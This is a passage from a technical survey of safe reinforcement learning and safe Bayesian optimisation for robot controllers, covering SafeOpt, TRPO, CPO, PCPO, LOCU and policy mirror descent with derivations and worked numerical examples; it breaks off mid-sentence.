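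Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this shortcut on an artificial function. With $\beta_n = 2$, 2,862 of 10,000 runs of SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting. With a sound formula for $\beta_n$ and the function's true norm, no run did. The shortcut may do better on a smoother problem, but a user cannot know this beforehand. A user also would not know the true norm, which Fiedler and colleagues knew only because they generated the function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that as long as safety depends on a bound on this norm, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice.

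Fiedler and colleagues propose to rely on a simpler assumption for safety. Suppose the performance changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between settings, and the measurement error is at most $E$. If a trial at $a$ measures $y$, the performance at any other setting $a'$ is at least

$$y - E - L\,\|a' - a\|.$$

With a floor of 0, $y = 0.5$, $E = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, every setting within 0.2 of $a$ is safe. An engineer can interpret $L$ as a maximum sensitivity and perhaps estimate it in simulation, but setting it too low again permits unsafe trials.

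Another approach is to estimate the norm from the trials. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because a bound that is too low risks unsafe trials and one too high makes the search overcautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) proves statistical guarantees for a norm estimate and uses its algorithm to tune policies in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum. Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating $L$ from data because the trials that supply the data must already be safe. The same objection seems to apply to the norm, at least for the earliest trials.

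Practical use has outpaced these guarantees. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) list applications of safe Bayesian optimisation to quadrotors, rotary drives, a pendulum and legged robots, and of a Lipschitz-based version to steering cars. They report that most practical applications fix the confidence factor at a value such as 2 or 3. They regard this as a useful precaution, but one that often invalidates the theory, and cite one study that traced actual safety violations to badly chosen model settings.

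These methods also suit only controllers with few parameters. The quadrotor's grid had 100 values for each of two gains, and the same resolution for six gains would require a trillion combinations. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version without a grid for a moderate number of parameters, but Wendl and colleagues still describe safe Bayesian optimisation as limited to a few. A neural-network policy can have thousands of parameters, none with a physical meaning like a gain's, so stability calculations and searches of this kind can't easily map its safe region.

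## Trust regions and cost limits: TRPO, CPO and PCPO, 2015–2020

Nobody can write down which weights of a large neural network are safe, so researchers who train neural-network policies began to define safety by what a policy does. The safe set is then all policies that satisfy $J_C(\pi) \le b$, where $J_C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost and $b$ is the limit in a constrained Markov decision process. This definition works for a policy of any size, including the 8,206-parameter policy for a simulated walker that Schulman, Levine and colleagues trained from scratch in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015).

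An engineer can check whether a list of gains satisfies a set of inequalities before the robot moves, but can't be certain that a policy meets a limit on expected cost. Expected cost depends on how the robot behaves, so the algorithm has to estimate it from trials. If a policy falls once in a thousand trials on average, a batch of 1,000 trials has a 0.37 probability of containing no falls. The trials also come from the current policy, while the limit has to hold for the next one, which nobody has run yet.

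### A natural gradient step of fixed length

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, deals with the same difficulty for reward. It starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

with the state frequencies $d^{\pi'}$ scaled to sum to one. The awkward part is $d^{\pi'}$, since the recorded trials show only the states that the old policy visits. TRPO substitutes $d^\pi$. The resulting surrogate has the right value and gradient at the current policy, but far away it can be badly wrong. Akrour, Pajarinen and colleagues (2019), in *Projections for Approximate Policy Iteration Algorithms*, point out that maximising it without restraint may produce a policy with a lower return than the old one.

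Schulman and colleagues proved that the new return is at least the surrogate minus $C$ times the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state, where

$$C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. An algorithm that maximises this lower bound never makes the policy worse. However, with $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty $C$ is 39,600 times $\varepsilon$, which permits only minute steps. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and sets a limit $\delta$ on the divergence, averaged over the visited states. The policies within that limit form the trust region.

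To compute the step, let $\Delta = \theta - \theta_k$ be the change in parameters and $g$ the gradient of expected return. The divergence is zero at $\Delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so its first derivative there is zero too. Its leading term is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, with $F$ the average Fisher information matrix. Linearising the surrogate as well leaves

$$\text{maximise } g^\top\Delta \quad \text{subject to } \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta \le \delta.$$

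This is the steepest-descent problem that defines the natural gradient, with the sign reversed because the aim is to raise the return. The solution is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\; F^{-1}g.$$

At every update, TRPO first computes a step along the natural policy gradient with squared length $2\delta$ in the Fisher metric. Under the 2013 equivalence, this is a mirror step with the potential $\tfrac12\theta^\top F\theta$ and a step size recalculated each time. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the actual divergence, rather than its quadratic approximation, is within the limit $\delta$. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

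For a large network the matrix $F$ is too big to store, so TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Fx = g$ using only products of $F$ with vectors. Ten iterations were enough, and with the products computed on a tenth of the data, the step took only slightly more computation than the gradient.

Setting the step length made a large difference in simulation. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. The older natural policy gradient, with the best fixed step size from a sweep, learned to swim but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward.

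Peters, Mülling and Altün had already limited the divergence between successive policies in 2010, in relative entropy policy search (REPS). *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) describes the idea as limiting how much information an update loses. REPS limits the change in the joint distribution of states and actions, while TRPO limits the change in the choice of action within each state and so avoids REPS's computationally demanding inner optimisation. According to *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017), REPS is a form of mirror descent, and using a limit instead of a penalty only changes the learning rate.

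### Why a small change of policy is not a safe one

A trust region limits how much the policy changes in each update, but it does not limit what the policy does. Suppose a robot takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 at each step, and an update raises this to 0.01. The divergence from the old policy to the new one is 0.0067, within the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used. But the chance of at least one dangerous action in 100 steps rises from about 10 per cent to 63 per cent.

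Averaging the divergence over states adds to the problem. A state that accounts for a thousandth of the robot's time can have a divergence of 10 without exceeding the average limit of 0.01, provided the policy stays the same elsewhere. The policy can therefore change completely in rare states, which may include emergencies. The limit also applies to each update separately, so it doesn't keep the policy close to where it started over a hundred updates. TRPO has no cost function, and its simulated hopper could fall over during training, after which the simulator started a new episode.

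### The CPO update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) added a cost limit to the trust region in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They wanted to avoid the drawbacks of earlier methods. A 2007 method projected the gradient once a limit was active but could not prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. A 2015 method required safety constraints that are linear in the policy's parameters.

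They first derived an update that provably never breaks the limit. It predicts the cost of the new policy and adds a safety term proportional to the square root of the divergence. When the discount factor is near 1, this term is so steep that the steps may become very small. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) leaves it out and solves

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le b,\\ & \text{average divergence from } \pi_k \le \delta.\end{aligned}$$

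Here $A_C$ is the cost advantage, the advantage computed with costs in place of rewards. Both expectations use the old policy's state frequencies, so recorded trials are enough to estimate them.

Let $a$ be the gradient of expected cost and $m = b - J_C(\pi_k)$ the margin that the current policy has left. After the same approximations as in TRPO, the problem is to maximise $g^\top\Delta$ subject to $a^\top\Delta \le m$ and $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta \le \delta$. With a multiplier $\nu$ for the cost limit and $\lambda$ for the trust region, setting the derivative to zero gives

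$$\Delta = \frac1\lambda\, F^{-1}(g - \nu a).$$

The update is therefore a natural gradient step on return minus $\nu$ times cost, and $\nu$ works as a price. To find the two multipliers, CPO solves the dual problem, which is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(q - 2r\nu + s\nu^2\big) + \nu m + \lambda\delta \qquad \text{over } \lambda > 0,\ \nu \ge 0,$$

where $q = g^\top F^{-1}g$, $r = g^\top F^{-1}a$ and $s = a^\top F^{-1}a$. (The paper prints $\lambda\delta/2$, which fits a trust region defined without the factor $\tfrac12$.) However many weights the network has, this leaves two unknowns.

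If the TRPO step already respects the cost limit, $\nu$ is zero and CPO takes that step. Otherwise the minimum is at

$$\nu = \frac{r - \lambda m}{s}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - m^2/s}},$$

and substituting these values splits the step into two parts:

$$\Delta = \frac{m}{s}\,F^{-1}a + \frac1\lambda\, F^{-1}\Big(g - \frac rs\, a\Big).$$

The term with $m$ brings the predicted cost exactly to the limit. The other term uses the rest of the permitted length to increase reward without changing the predicted cost. CPO therefore moves to the boundary of the safe set whenever reward increases in that direction, and then moves along the boundary.

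A bad estimate can leave the policy so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region would bring it back, which happens when the excess is greater than $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. CPO then ignores reward and takes a natural gradient step on cost alone, at full length:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\; F^{-1}a.$$

In both cases, a line search then uses the sampled estimates to check the limits. CPO computes the Lagrange multiplier for its cost constraint from scratch at each update, whereas primal-dual methods adjust theirs gradually from one update to the next.

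### How loose the guarantee is

If CPO solves its problem exactly, the expected cost of the next policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The number $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess is 1,400 times $\varepsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have an expected cost above $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. With $\varepsilon_C = 0.1$, the theorem allows the policy to exceed its limit by 140, which is more than this maximum. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

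The looseness comes from the shift in state frequencies. Achiam and colleagues bound this shift by

$$\sum_s \big|d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times\text{(average total variation distance between the policies)}.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. A divergence limit of 0.01 keeps its average below 0.071, so the right side can be as large as 14. But the left side cannot exceed 2 for any two distributions. Using 2 instead of 14 in the proof limits the excess to $200\,\varepsilon_C$ for every policy that meets the surrogate cost limit, however far it is from the old one. The trust region therefore doesn't tighten the bound at these settings. It does so only when $\delta$ falls below about 0.0002, and guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 with $\varepsilon_C = 0.1$ would require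 $\delta \approx 5\times10^{-7}$.

In practice the excess may be much smaller, partly because $\varepsilon_C$ shrinks if the policy changes little in every state. The trust region limits only the average change across states, so it doesn't ensure this. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, but the algorithm has only estimates.

### Stepping onto the limit

The two-action example shows the effect of estimation errors. Let the rewarded action also cost 1, so that expected reward and expected cost are both $p$, and set the cost limit at 0.6. With only one state, the state frequencies cannot shift, so the surrogate is exact. At $p = 0.5$ the Fisher information is 4. With $\delta = 0.01$ and no line search, CPO takes a step of length $\sqrt{0.02/4} = 0.071$, to $p = 0.571$. Another full step would reach 0.641, so CPO stops at the limit of 0.6. If the cost estimates were exact, it would stay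 there.

Suppose instead that CPO estimates the cost as $\hat p_k = p_k + e_k$, with $e_k$ the error. Near the limit it tries to use up the margin that it believes it has:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + (0.6 - \hat p_k) = 0.6 - e_k.$$

Each new policy therefore misses the limit by the error in the latest estimate. Underestimates are about as common as overestimates, so roughly half of the updates violate the limit. Increasing the trials per update from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error from 0.05 to 0.005, which makes the violations smaller but no less frequent. Aiming at 0.5 instead of 0.6 would make them less frequent, because with 100 trials only an error more than twice the typical size would then break the limit.

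Later comparisons with C-TRPO, a method from 2024, found the same pattern in larger tasks, with CPO's cost oscillating around the limit.

Achiam and colleagues expected some violations of the cost limit, so they built in a margin. They added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and constrained the total. In their tests, this compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation error. The margin depends on how well a neural network predicts failures, so it offers no guarantee.

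### What CPO did in simulation

The experiments used three simulated robots (a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid) and networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. In the Circle task, the reward was highest for running around a wide circle, but each step outside a narrower strip incurred a cost of 1. In the Gather task, the robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs. Achiam and colleagues tested every combination of robot and task except the humanoid in Gather. They compared CPO with unconstrained TRPO and with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region.

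CPO approximately enforced the limit in all the environments and tracked it almost exactly in the two simplest. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the method could adjust its penalty weight. Starting with a very high penalty weight prevented violations in the point-mass tasks, but it could greatly reduce the return.

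Fixed penalties did worse. In Ant-Circle, a penalty weight of 1 produced a policy with very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. This is a good reason to set a cost limit and let the algorithm choose the penalty weight.

The results are weaker as evidence of safety. The cost limit in Ant-Circle and Humanoid-Circle was 10, so a robot could spend time outside the strip in every trial and still meet the limit. In all but one environment, the comparison with the other methods used the true cost plus a failure prediction, which is higher than the true cost alone. Each update used 50,000 to 100,000 simulated time steps, far more than a physical robot could collect between updates.

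### PCPO: reward first, then projection

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, separate the two parts of the problem. Their method, PCPO, takes the full TRPO step and then, if the predicted cost is over the limit, moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised constraint $a^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le m$. With $v$ for the parameters after the TRPO step,

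$$\theta_{k+1} = v - \max\left(0,\ \frac{a^\top(v-\theta_k) - m}{a^\top L^{-1}a}\right) L^{-1}a.$$

The matrix $L$ defines the distance used to find the nearest point. For the Kullback–Leibler version, Yang and colleagues approximate the divergence by its quadratic term, so $L = F$. The formula is then the closed-form metric projection onto a single linear limit, and the whole update is a projected natural gradient step like that of Thomas and colleagues. The 2013 method projected onto a fixed region that an engineer had specified, whereas PCPO estimates a new half-space from each batch of trials. PCPO projects exactly onto this half-space, which only approximates the safe set.

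The Euclidean version uses $L = I$, which gives the mismatched projection that Thomas and colleagues warned against. Yang and colleagues showed that the two versions can converge to different points on the boundary.

Their theorem nevertheless states that the Euclidean version lowers the negative return $f$ at each step if the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is at most 1 and the step size is below $2/M$, where $M$ bounds how fast the gradient of $f$ changes. The triangle example contradicts this. There, the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is 1 and $M$ is 2, so a step size of 0.1 meets the theorem's conditions, but Euclidean projection moved the search from the constrained optimum to the corner, where $f$ is higher. With the sloping edge as the only constraint, as in PCPO's setting, $f$ rises from −0.0936 to 0.070.

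The Euclidean projection can still be preferable in practice. The corresponding result for the Kullback–Leibler projection guarantees descent only for step sizes below $2/M$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $F$. That eigenvalue is close to zero when the trials provide little information about some direction in parameter space, and in that case the Kullback–Leibler projection can also move the parameters too far. Yang and colleagues suggest monitoring the largest and smallest singular values of $F$ during training and choosing the projection accordingly.

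They tested PCPO on two of the simulated-robot environments from Achiam and colleagues and on two traffic-management tasks with fairness limits. On average, PCPO had more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods. Neither projection was better throughout, and they concluded that the choice depends on the task.

*CSPO* (2026) notes that PCPO enforces the constraint only after the reward step, which can make its final step shorter than CPO's. Suppose the policy is already on the cost limit, $F$ is the identity, the cost gradient is $a = (1, 0)$, the reward gradient is $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the maximum step length is 0.1. PCPO's reward step is $(0.06, 0.08)$, which the projection reduces to $(0, 0.08)$. CPO would use the full length and move by $(0, 0.1)$. PCPO's final step gets shorter as the reward direction gets closer to the cost direction.

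PCPO needs no separate recovery step. If the two-action policy is at $p = 0.7$, CPO's recovery step lowers $p$ by 0.065, the most the trust region permits, to 0.635. PCPO moves directly to 0.6, which is outside the trust region. For a policy that satisfies the limit, PCPO's worst-case bound is the same as CPO's. For one that exceeds it by $h$, the term $\delta$ becomes $\delta + h^2/(2s)$ because the update can leave the trust region. PCPO's bounds apply only when it uses the Kullback–Leibler projection.

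### Several limits at once

A robot may have separate limits on speed, collisions and energy. CPO's dual then has one multiplier per limit, and finding the multipliers involves inverting the matrix of products $a_i^\top F^{-1}a_j$ between constraint gradients. If two of these gradients are almost parallel, the matrix is almost singular. For example, if two gradients have unit length and their product is 0.99, an error of 0.01 in one of the equations changes one multiplier by about $+0.5$ and the other by about $-0.5$. PCPO avoids the inversion by projecting onto the limits in turn, but projecting onto one limit may make the policy violate another again.

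Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, address this by changing coordinates. The best step is always a combination of the natural gradients of the reward and the costs, so with three limits the search has only four dimensions, even if the network has thousands of weights. Put these natural gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix $S$ and define

$$E = S\,(S^\top F S)^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad E^\top F E = I.$$

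Writing the step as $\Delta = Ew$ turns the trust region into an ordinary ball, $\|w\| \le \sqrt{2\delta}$, and each cost limit into a flat boundary. This is the same coordinate change, $z = G^{1/2}x$, that makes metric projection Euclidean, but restricted to the few relevant directions. The construction treats all the gradients symmetrically, so their order doesn't affect the result.

LOCU also discards any limit that no step inside the trust region could reach. When several gradients are nearly parallel, it uses only one of them to build the coordinates but still enforces all their limits. If the current policy violates some limits, LOCU looks for a direction that reduces those violations without breaking the limits the policy already meets.

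Lim and Yoo tested LOCU and other methods with narrow feasible regions and with strongly interacting limits. LOCU met every limit in both, and its return fell by about 21 per cent. The other methods' returns fell by 26 to 49 per cent in the narrow regions and 13 to 32 per cent with interacting limits, and they often violated the limits. LOCU still relies on linearised costs estimated from trials, so its better coordinates make the step more stable but don't remove errors in the limits.

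## Mirror descent over policies: an exact equivalence, from 2017

TRPO, CPO and PCPO rebuild their metric at every update, so they have no single potential and lose the convergence proofs that depend on one. From 2017, researchers found a fixed potential by optimising the policy itself, or the frequencies it produces, instead of the policy's parameters. If the policy is small enough to store as a table, the natural policy gradient is exactly a mirror descent step in every state. This equivalence led to fast convergence rates, but it does not keep expected cost below a limit.

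### Reward and cost as linear functions

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to one. Each visit to $(s,a)$ earns $R(s,a)$ and costs $c(s,a)$, so adding up over all pairs gives

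$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\omega_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a), \qquad J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\omega_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $\omega$, although neither is generally linear in the policy. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 if it opens a gate and then walks through. One policy never does either, and another always does both. Averaging their action probabilities gives a robot that opens the gate half the time and walks through an open gate half the time, so its return is 0.25 on average. Averaging their occupancy measures gives 0.5, halfway between the two policies' returns. The resulting policy opens the gate half the time but always walks through an open one.

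The possible occupancy measures satisfy a set of linear equations. With $\rho$ the distribution of starting states, every state $s'$ must obey

$$\sum_a \omega(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\omega(s,a),$$

so a robot can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Together with $\omega \ge 0$, these equations define a convex set with flat sides. A cost limit removes the part of the set on the far side of one more flat boundary. As Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, point out, a constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear program. The safe set here consists of all policies whose expected cost is within the limit, and in these coordinates it is convex.

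A standard solver could find the best safe policy directly if the transition probabilities $P$ were known. A learning robot does not know them, so it improves its policy in steps.

### Conditional entropy as a potential

In *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes*, Neu, Jonsson and Gómez identified the potential behind TRPO. It is the negative conditional entropy,

$$\psi(\omega) = \sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\log\pi_\omega(a \mid s), \qquad \pi_\omega(a \mid s) = \frac{\omega(s,a)}{\sum_b\omega(s,b)},$$

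which is highest when the policy's choices are most predictable. To find its Bregman divergence, differentiate with respect to $\omega(s,a)$. The logarithm contributes $\log\pi_\omega(a \mid s)$, and the remaining terms are $1 - \sum_b \pi_\omega(b \mid s) = 0$. Putting this gradient into the definition of the divergence gives

$$D_\psi(\omega,\omega') = \sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\log\pi_\omega(a \mid s) - \sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\log\pi_{\omega'}(a \mid s).$$

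This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in each state, averaged over the states that $\omega$ visits. It is never negative, so $\psi$ is convex.

The function $\psi$ is not strictly convex over arbitrary vectors, since doubling all the frequencies leaves the policy unchanged and the divergence at zero. This problem disappears over achievable occupancy measures if every policy visits every state, because the policy then determines its own occupancy measure. Neu and colleagues worked with long-run average reward and note that their conclusions also hold for discounted problems.

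Mirror descent with this potential maximises $\sum\omega R - \tfrac1\alpha D_\psi(\omega,\omega_k)$ over the achievable occupancy measures. It needs no linear approximation of the return, because the return is linear in $\omega$. But the divergence averages over the states that the *new* policy visits, and predicting those requires the transition probabilities. TRPO averages over the old policy's states instead, so Neu and colleagues call it approximate mirror descent.

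The two averages almost agree for short steps, but they can differ greatly when the new policy takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose the divergence is 10 in a state that takes up a thousandth of the old policy's time but would take up a fifth of the new policy's. That state adds only 0.01 to TRPO's average, but it adds 2 to the exact divergence. The exact mirror step would therefore limit some of the abrupt changes in rare states that TRPO permits.

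### The natural policy gradient for a table

The simplest policy to analyse has one parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for every state and action and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_{s,b}}}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, state its natural gradient step exactly, crediting the form of the update to Kakade. His regression for the weights $w$ gives a short derivation, here with the advantages as the values to fit. For a softmax table,

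$$w^\top\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s) = w_{s,a} - \sum_b\pi(b \mid s)\,w_{s,b}.$$

Now try $w_{s,a} = A^\pi(s,a)$. The advantages in a state average to zero under the policy, so the sum vanishes and the fit is perfect. The natural gradient is therefore the table of advantages. Adding $\alpha$ times this table to the parameters gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\frac{e^{\alpha A^{\pi_k}(s,a)}}{Z_k(s)},$$

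where $Z_k(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

For comparison, take the mirror descent problem in a single state, with negative entropy as potential:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_a p(a)\,A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \frac1\alpha\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} \quad\text{over probability vectors } p.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log\big(p(a)/\pi_k(a \mid s)\big)$ equal to $\alpha A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ plus a constant, which is the same update. Neu and colleagues had already derived this formula for a version of TRPO that penalises the divergence instead of limiting it. For a tabular policy, the natural policy gradient, penalised TRPO and mirror descent in each state therefore all give the same update, at any step size.

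The equivalence holds only if the mirror step removes the factor $d^\pi(s)$ from the gradient of the return with respect to $\pi(a \mid s)$. Otherwise, mirror descent with one step size for the whole table would learn slowly in rarely visited states. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, absorb the factor into a separate step size for each state. In the natural gradient, the inverse of the Fisher matrix cancels it. This is why the natural gradient easily solved Kakade's two-state problem, which held up the ordinary gradient for millions of steps. The disadvantage is that a robot with few recordings of a state changes its behaviour there as quickly as in other states, using an advantage estimate that is likely to be poor.

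In the two-action example, the action values are 1 and 0 and their average at $p = 0.5$ is 0.5, so the advantages are $0.5$ and $-0.5$. With step size 1, the update multiplies the first action's probability by $e^{0.5}$ and the second's by $e^{-0.5}$. Dividing each result by their sum gives $p = 0.731$, the same as the mirror step in log-odds.

If the rewarded action also has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.6, this step breaks the limit. With a step size of 0.4, the expected cost would end just below 0.6, but a second step of the same size would raise it to 0.69. The entropy potential has no term that depends on cost, so the exact equivalence does not make training safer unless the potential or the objective changes. The barrier methods of 2024 and 2025 change the potential, and primal-dual methods change the objective.

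### How fast the method converges

A fixed potential restores the cancellation that fails when the metric changes at every step. Let $D_k(s)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best policy $\pi^*$ to $\pi_k$ in state $s$. Solving the softmax update for the advantage and substituting it into the identity of Kakade and Langford gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[D_k(s) - D_{k+1}(s) + \log Z_k(s)\big].$$

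When we sum over many updates, all the divergences except the first and last cancel, because each is averaged using the visiting frequencies of $\pi^*$, which stay the same throughout training. Agarwal and colleagues bound the remaining terms by showing that a large $\log Z_k$ implies a large improvement in the policy's return. Since the total improvement is limited, so is the sum of these terms.

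With rewards between 0 and 1, $m$ actions and a uniform starting policy, the result after $T$ updates is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_T) \le \frac{\log m}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha\, T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\, T}.$$

The bound holds for every positive step size and does not depend on the number of states. The method converges to the global optimum even though the return is not concave in the parameters, and the return never falls from one update to the next.

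The natural gradient has a much lower bound on the number of updates needed than the ordinary gradient. The same authors analyse an ordinary gradient method for softmax tables that adds a term to stop probabilities from becoming too small. For 100 states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, their bound on the updates needed to come within 1 of the best return is more than $10^{13}$. The bound for the natural gradient is 200, if the step size is large enough. Both are worst-case bounds, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

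These rates assume exact advantages, which a robot doesn't have. In theory a larger step size only helps, but it can hurt when an algorithm has to learn about its surroundings, as a small experiment by Neu and colleagues shows. They put an agent in a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, the largest being furthest away. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from its own samples, 500 in each of 500 iterations. With very small steps, all the algorithms performed poorly. With very large ones, they settled too soon on the reward of 50. They sometimes reached the largest reward, but only with step sizes in between.

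Policy mirror descent generalises the method by allowing other potentials. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, credit its update to a 2023 paper by Lan. In every state it solves

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_p\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\,D_\psi\big(p,\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

Jia and Lan (2026) list squared Euclidean distance and the Tsallis divergence as alternatives to the Kullback–Leibler divergence in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*. The objective can also include an extra convex term, for example to keep the policy random.

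If the step sizes grow, policy mirror descent can converge much faster than $1/T$. Let $g_k(s)$ be the amount by which the value of $\pi_k$ in state $s$ falls short of the best value. Comparing the mirror step with the choice $p = \pi^*$ gives, for exact action values,

$$g_{k+1}(s) + \frac{1}{\alpha_k}D_\psi(\pi^*,\pi_{k+1})(s) \;\le\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_k(s')\big] + \frac{1}{\alpha_k}D_\psi(\pi^*,\pi_k)(s),$$

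where $s'$ is the next state under $\pi^*$. Average both sides over the long-run state frequencies of $\pi^*$, so that $s$ and $s'$ have the same distribution. If every step size is $1/\gamma$ times the one before, the averaged left side shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma$ per update. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound halves about every 69 updates. Over 1,000 updates the step size grows by a factor of about 23,000. By then the divergence term has little effect on the policy, and each update almost switches to the action with the highest estimated value. That is reasonable when the values are exact, but a robot that estimates them from a few trials effectively loses the only term that kept its new policy near one it had already tried.

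### What changes with neural networks

An algorithm that stores its policy in a table can change the policy in one state without affecting any other. A neural network shares its weights between states, so the exact mirror step may lead to a policy that the network cannot represent. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) note in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that the map from network weights to occupancy measures is highly non-convex. The problem is still a linear program over occupancy measures, but a network can only follow curved paths through the feasible set.

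DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, show how bad this can be with a two-state example. The agent can go left or right. Switching states costs 2, staying in the left state costs 1 per step, and staying in the right state is free. The policy must use the same probability $\theta$ of going right in both states, as if the agent couldn't tell them apart. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and a 60 per cent chance of starting on the left, always going left is a local minimum, even though its expected cost is 5.4 and always going right has an expected cost of only 1.2.

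The action values explain why. Under the policy that always goes left, the total cost from the left state is 5 for staying and 6.8 for going right once and then returning. From the right state, staying one more step is better, with a cost of 4.8 against 6 for going left. A tabular policy would first switch to staying in the right state, after which going there would cost only 2. The restricted policy cannot become more likely to stay in the right state without also becoming more likely to go right from the left state. It spends most of its time in the left state, where going right has the higher cost under the current policy. The natural gradient doesn't help, because with one parameter the metric only rescales the gradient and cannot change its sign. A search that starts with $\theta$ below about 0.32 therefore moves towards the bad policy.

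DeWeese and Qu attribute the problem to the policy gradient evaluating a change to only one action, with the old policy followed afterwards. They instead evaluate a change held for $k$ steps. In the left state, going right for $k$ steps and then reverting costs $2 + 6\,(0.8)^k$, which falls below 5 when $k = 4$. They prove that, with this gradient, projected gradient descent and mirror descent reach a cost that approaches that of the best deterministic policy in the class exponentially fast as $k$ grows. The proof assumes that training can use any probability distribution over the deterministic policies in the class, which is more freedom than a single network offers. On a robot, the method would also mean committing to an untested behaviour for several steps at a time.

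Another difficulty is that the Fisher matrix is singular, even for a softmax table, because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest of the equivalent steps, though for a table any of them would give the same policy. In a network, the choice can matter because a change to the weights may leave the policy unchanged in every state the robot has visited but alter it in states the robot has not reached. The recorded data are not enough to identify which of the equivalent steps is harmless in those states.

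Estimation errors also weaken the guarantee. For general smooth policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of the *best* policy found in $T$ updates, compared with any chosen reference policy, is at most

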